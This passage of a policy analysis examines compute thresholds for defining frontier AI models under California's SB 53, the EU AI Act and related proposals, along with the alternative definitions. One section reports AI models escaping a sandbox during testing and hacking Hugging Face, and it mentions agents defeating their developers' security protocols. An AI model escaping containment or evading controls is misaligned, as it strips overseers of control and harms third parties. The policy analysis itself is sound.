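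Developers first train a model on a very large amount of data (pre-training), then improve it by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. They may also use another model to write some of the training data (synthetic data). When the first thresholds appeared, there was no agreed standard for which of these steps to count toward training compute, and published estimates usually covered only the final pre-training run.

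The legislatures chose to count more than pre-training compute. California's SB 53 adds up the compute used for the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, and the Illinois text is the same. Recital 111 of the EU's AI Act counts compute used for everything meant to improve the model before deployment, explicitly including synthetic data generation. If a developer uses 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, its model is a frontier model in California, although pre-training alone would leave it below the threshold.

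Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training compute. They argue that scaling laws relate performance to pre-training compute, and that fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% more compute (14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of). Counting fine-tuning would also require developers to measure compute again for every fine-tuned version. That practical objection still holds, but the argument that fine-tuning adds little compute is now much weaker, because developers put far more compute into reinforcement learning. In 2024, Heim and Koessler already cited estimates that improvements after pre-training could raise performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute. They wanted regulators to detect these improvements by testing the finished model.

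Lawmakers also have to decide who is responsible when one company modifies another's model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to pass the threshold, so on a natural reading, a company that downloads a frontier model and fine-tunes it modestly is not one. The European Commission addressed the problem in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. As a rule of thumb, the guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs.

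### Who can change the number

Any fixed compute threshold will become outdated. *Legal Considerations* cites the American export controls of the 1990s, which defined a supercomputer by its theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon exceeded the threshold, the Clinton administration had to raise it repeatedly, and eventually the unit itself became useless.

The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's compute threshold and add benchmarks through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. California's SB 1047 would have let a state agency set new compute thresholds from 2027, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million training-cost threshold.

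SB 53 gives no agency this power. According to the committee's analysis, an earlier draft let the Attorney General adjust a definition by regulation, but this was removed in response to opposition. Instead, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and send recommendations to the legislature. It must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Compute does well on all three criteria, so the review is more likely to lead to a new threshold than a new kind of test. The version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that went to the second chamber requires a similar report from 2029.

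If Congress wrote a federal definition, it could let an agency set the compute threshold, but American administrative law can make this slow and risky. An agency must normally publish its proposed rule, take comments and answer them. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) gives internal averages of 3.5 years for a rule at the Food and Drug Administration and 1.5 years at the Department of Transportation. Agencies can skip steps for "good cause", and Congress can shorten the procedure by statute.

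The agency may then have to defend its definition in court. Until 2024, federal judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright*, and judges now follow an agency's reading only if it persuades them. *Legal Considerations* cites a 2011 case in which manufacturers argued that a three-horsepower motor was too powerful to be a "small electric motor". The court found the statute ambiguous and deferred to the Energy Department, which would find it harder to win today. Under the separate "major questions" doctrine, an agency also needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political significance. An agency with power to update a compute figure might therefore lose in court if it switched to a capability test, even if a new technique had made compute useless as a guide to capability.

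Congress can avoid most of this by expressly authorizing the agency to define and update the term and stating what kinds of criteria it should use. A very broad grant could still be challenged, because the Constitution limits how much legislative power Congress can delegate. That limit is lenient now, but several commentators expect the Supreme Court to tighten it. These federal doctrines did not stop California from letting a state agency set the compute threshold. Its legislature did so in SB 1047 and chose not to in SB 53.

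### How many models will cross the lines

The compute thresholds will probably need updating. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have passed 10^25 training operations by the end of 2028, with a median of 165. For 10^26 operations, the range is 45 to 148, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90% intervals.

The forecast starts from the total compute available for AI, which Kumar and Manning assume will grow about 4.1-fold a year. That rate averages a published forecast (3.4) and the historical trend in training (6.3), with weights they admit are subjective. They assign 40% of the compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divide this training compute among models of different sizes following the pattern from 2017 to 2023, when models within a factor of ten of the year's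 largest used roughly 90% of training compute. The largest model's share varies between 5% and 50% across a thousand simulations.

| By the end of | Models above 10^25 (median) | Models above 10^26 (median) |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 7 |
| 2026 | 77 | 24 |
| 2027 | 117 | 47 |
| 2028 | 165 | 81 |

Kumar and Manning tested the method on 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside their intervals. They call this considerable evidence, but they had fitted the method to data from those same years, which weakens the test. Their database also leaves out obscure models, which biases the medians downwards. But the count includes models that nobody will offer in Europe and some image and video generators that the AI Act may not cover. The forecast counts models rather than companies, so the number of developers a regulator must deal with will be smaller.

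The figures are much less certain than the trend, which is that a fixed threshold covers more models every year. With the threshold at 10^25, the Commission could receive dozens of new notifications a year, each of which could lead to a dispute over the presumption. Kumar and Manning find that a moving threshold, covering models within a factor of ten of the largest yet trained, would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. But a developer planning a training run of several months could not be sure where the threshold would be at the end of it, since a rival might train a larger model in the meantime.

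## Objections to compute thresholds, and the alternatives

Kumar and Manning forecast how many models a fixed threshold will cover. Most critics of compute thresholds raise a more basic objection, that training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is.

### Small models that beat large ones

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made this case early in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), calling the thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She looked at the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models, and found a growing number of models with more than 13 billion parameters that scored below the best model under that size. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, with 180 billion.

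These comparisons use parameter counts, but a small model can still use a lot of compute if it is trained on a lot of text. Falcon 180B was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and Llama 3 8B on about 15 trillion. By the usual formula, Falcon's training took 3.8 × 10^24 operations and Llama's took 7.2 × 10^23. Llama, the better model, therefore used about a fifth of the compute, although it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. The difference in compute is smaller than the difference in parameters, but it still counts against compute as a proxy for capability. Hooker attributes such gains to better training methods and cleaner data, such as text with duplicates removed.

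She also argues that nobody can predict which abilities appear at which scale, and that no government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over another number. Harms such as toxic text and leaks of memorised private data already occur in models far below either threshold.

Heim and Koessler have an answer to the last point, since they don't want rules about everyday harms to depend on compute at all. The lack of justification for the thresholds is harder to excuse. No deployed model met the American threshold when Hooker wrote, so legislators were guessing how much compute would make a model dangerous.

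### Better algorithms

Even a well-chosen number goes out of date, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined many benchmarks into a single scale, which lets them compare models that never took the same tests. They estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about sixfold a year. After t years, then, a capability that once took 10^26 operations takes

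10^26 / 6^t

which is about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The requirement falls by a factor of ten in about 15 months. Newsom signed SB 53 almost exactly 15 months before December 2026, so on this estimate a developer could now match a 10^26 model of that time with roughly 10^25 operations. If the true gain were only threefold a year, the same fall would take a little over two years.

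A fixed threshold can cover too few models for one purpose and too many for another. If a legislature is worried about a fixed danger, such as a model that could help someone build a weapon, the threshold should fall as algorithms improve. If it is worried about the unknown abilities of the newest models, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. A fixed number becomes less suitable for either purpose over time, and the usual advice to "update the threshold" doesn't tell the legislature whether to raise or lower it unless the legislature has said which purpose it has in mind.

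### Capability that the count misses

Updating the thresholds would be enough to account for more efficient pre-training, but Epoch AI (2025), a research group, argued in a post written with contributors from Google DeepMind that the training process itself has changed. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99% of training compute. Developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason, which adds more capability per operation than pre-training does.

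Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, which it believes OpenAI built from GPT-4o. The extra training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, so it would add little to the total counted under a compute threshold. But o1 scored 77% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o, and 95% on a set of hard mathematics problems, compared with 50%. Part of the improvement came from letting o1 compute for longer before answering, which is not counted as training compute.

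The example relies on guesses about OpenAI's methods, but DeepSeek's R1-Zero gives similar evidence. Its score on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reinforcement learning that used a fifth as much compute as pre-training.

Other contributions are harder to count. One model may supply training examples for another, or grade its answers during reinforcement learning, and most legal definitions don't specify whether that compute belongs in the total. Tools can also improve a model without changing its parameters. Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, makes a model far better at programming by giving it access to files and outside programs. Two products can therefore pose different risks even if they contain the same model, with the same training compute.

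Epoch AI sees much the same practical advantages in compute thresholds as Heim and Koessler do, and it doesn't conclude that legislators should abandon them. It expects the most capable models to keep coming from the companies that spend the most on computing. In its view, the purpose of measuring compute is to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, which takes less accuracy than predicting what they can do.

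### Compute as a first filter

This is also the main reply to Hooker. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), the expert group that Newsom convened in 2024 accepted compute on those terms but advised against using it alone. Heim and Koessler had already taken the same position.

The first-filter argument is a good reply to the objection that thresholds cover harmless models. The developer of such a model files a notification, runs some tests and is then free of the heavier duties. But it is a poor reply to the objection that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold never reaches the second stage of testing. The EU has a partial remedy, since the Commission can designate a model below 10^25, but SB 53 has no remedy. The argument therefore depends on the factual assumption that few dangerous models fall below the threshold.

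### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them. They reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Constantin reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes days later. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the hack, and the public learned of it because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

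Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That could refer to the 10^26 compute threshold or to the kind of event that developers must report.

The second explanation is sufficient by itself. *SB 53* requires reports of a "critical safety incident", which must be one of four things:

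- unauthorised access to a frontier model's parameters that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or injury
- a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

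A data breach without casualties does not fit the injury-based categories and is far too small for the catastrophic one. Only the deception category might apply. The state could argue that a sandbox escape is deception, but OpenAI could reply that exploiting a software flaw deceives nobody, or that the breach did not show a greater risk of catastrophe. The hack could therefore have gone unreported even if both models were trained with far more than 10^26 operations.

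OpenAI's request to California in August fits this reading. The company wanted the law extended to models in training or evaluation, and it wanted developers to monitor for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Hugging Face hack meets that description, which does not require an injury.

It is unclear whether the compute threshold would also have excluded the two models. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, told Pho that Newsom should have signed SB 1047. But SB 1047 had the same 10^26 threshold and added a cost condition, so any model trained with too little compute for SB 53 would also have fallen outside SB 1047.

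*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, explains that the law's purpose is to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. The gap sits awkwardly with that purpose. Frontier developers must normally report a critical incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, but in this case the definition exempted the most informative event of the year from reporting.

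### Anthropic's disclosure

A disclosure on 4 December 2026 cast doubt on the compute threshold itself. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that outside estimates had usually been too high. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, notes a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning. SB 53 also counts that stage, so Anthropic did not get a figure below the law's threshold by leaving it out.

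Anthropic did not name the models. But under California's SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations is not a "frontier model", however capable it is, so the company does not have to publish a transparency report when it releases one. These models are direct evidence against the assumption behind the first filter because they were among the best in the world, while Hooker's examples were small models that beat inefficient large ones.

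McCandlish also said that Anthropic had been proposing a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June, and he cited a recent California review on the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed. He probably meant the report that California's Government Operations Agency released on 18 November 2026, which is separate from the expert report of June 2025. Newsom commissioned the November report in September, in *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), after revelations that AI agents had defeated their developers' security protocols.

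The announcement, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), describes recommendations for broader incident reporting, emergency shutdown powers and independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment. Testing before release would deal with much of the Hugging Face problem. The report also recommends that the state set baseline standards for "all AI companies". If California means this literally, it no longer needs a compute threshold for those standards, but it has to define an AI company, and a broad definition could again cover makers of calculators and thermostats.

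David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked Anthropic's draft federal bill, which sets a lower threshold of 10^25 for frontier models. He wrote that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The worry is reasonable for a compute threshold on its own. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, about three times as many models will be above 10^25 as above 10^26 at the end of 2026, and start-ups can afford a 10^25 training run. But if the duties apply only to large developers, as McCandlish described the proposal, the size condition protects start-ups and the compute threshold matters much less to them.

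The lower threshold would not last long either. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls sixfold a year, what takes 10^26 operations in December 2026 will take 10^25 by about March 2028. Some Claude models may already be close to 10^25, since Anthropic said that many used "considerably less" than 10^26.

### Judging the alternatives

Schuett's requirements can be applied to the other ways of defining a frontier model. The verdicts below are matters of judgement, as his were. They leave out understandability, because only specialists need to apply these definitions. (Specialists slip too: CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of frontier AI rules, explains FLOPs as operations per second.)

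| Definition based on | Not over-inclusive | Not under-inclusive | Precise | Practicable | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed amount of compute | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Capability | Yes | Only with reliable tests | Only if the law names the tests | Not before training | Mostly |
| Distance from the best models | Partly | No | Depends on the measure | No | Yes |
| The developer's size or spending | No | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly |

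**Capability.** A capability-based definition covers models by what they can do, so it targets the risk directly. Its weakness is still timing, because the Hugging Face hack happened during testing, before OpenAI could have had a complete set of results. The tests must also be reliable, but a model may fail one only because it lacked the right tools or instructions.

The wording can also leave loopholes. California's new report recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor "without human input". Unlike Schuett's version, this covers a model that improves its successor instead of itself. But a company that has one engineer approve each design could argue that a human gave input.

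A numerical capability score would be more precise. Most benchmarks become too easy within a few years, but Ho and colleagues built a scale that avoids this by joining old tests to new ones. A legislature could set a threshold on such a scale and leave it unchanged as algorithms improved. But the scale measures general ability, so a model could have a modest score and still be dangerous in biology.

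Another candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed in November that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only when they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike a compute count, loss reflects improvements in algorithms, and researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be. But it does not reflect reinforcement learning, so it does not capture the gains that Epoch AI described. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

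**Distance from the best models.** Some definitions change as the best models improve. In 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI jointly described frontier models as ones that "exceed the capabilities currently present in the most advanced existing models". That description works for a research programme but would be odd in a statute, because a model would stop qualifying as soon as a better one appeared. Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts automatically to a percentile of the models released each year, using an index of several measures instead of compute alone.

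A relative definition never needs an amendment, but it leaves developers as unsure whether they are covered as Kumar and Manning's moving threshold would. A dangerous model can also fall outside the definition when competitors overtake it, even though it is no safer. Relative definitions therefore suit duties that concern novelty, such as testing for unknown abilities, much better than duties to guard against a known danger.

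**The developer.** An entity-based definition covers companies by traits such as revenue or research spending. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. Their argument has since become stronger, because a law that applied to OpenAI as a company could have covered the two escaped models without anyone calculating their training compute or deciding whether they were finished. Kaplan's disclosure also supports the argument. He still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, so a company's total compute may be a better sign of its importance than the amount it used for any one model.

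A size threshold would exempt a small developer with a dangerous model, and falling training costs make such a developer more likely. Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations at about $70 million in 2024. If algorithms improve sixfold a year and the price of compute halves every two years, matching that model in 2026 would cost about $1 million. Both rates are rough, and the figure leaves out salaries and failed experiments, but a company with that budget would be far below any plausible size threshold.

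SB 53 already combines compute with revenue. The Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee added the revenue condition to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. At the same time, it required developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols, so capability tests help determine what precautions a covered model needs.

All of this comes after the compute test, so none of it applies to a model below 10^26 operations. A legislature that wants to cover such models has to join its conditions with "or". It could cover any model that exceeds a compute threshold, shows a listed dangerous capability, or is trained by one of the largest developers. This rule would be harder to apply, because a start-up below the compute threshold could no longer determine its status by calculating its training compute. It would have to test its model for the listed capabilities, even if the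 law turned out not to require testing.
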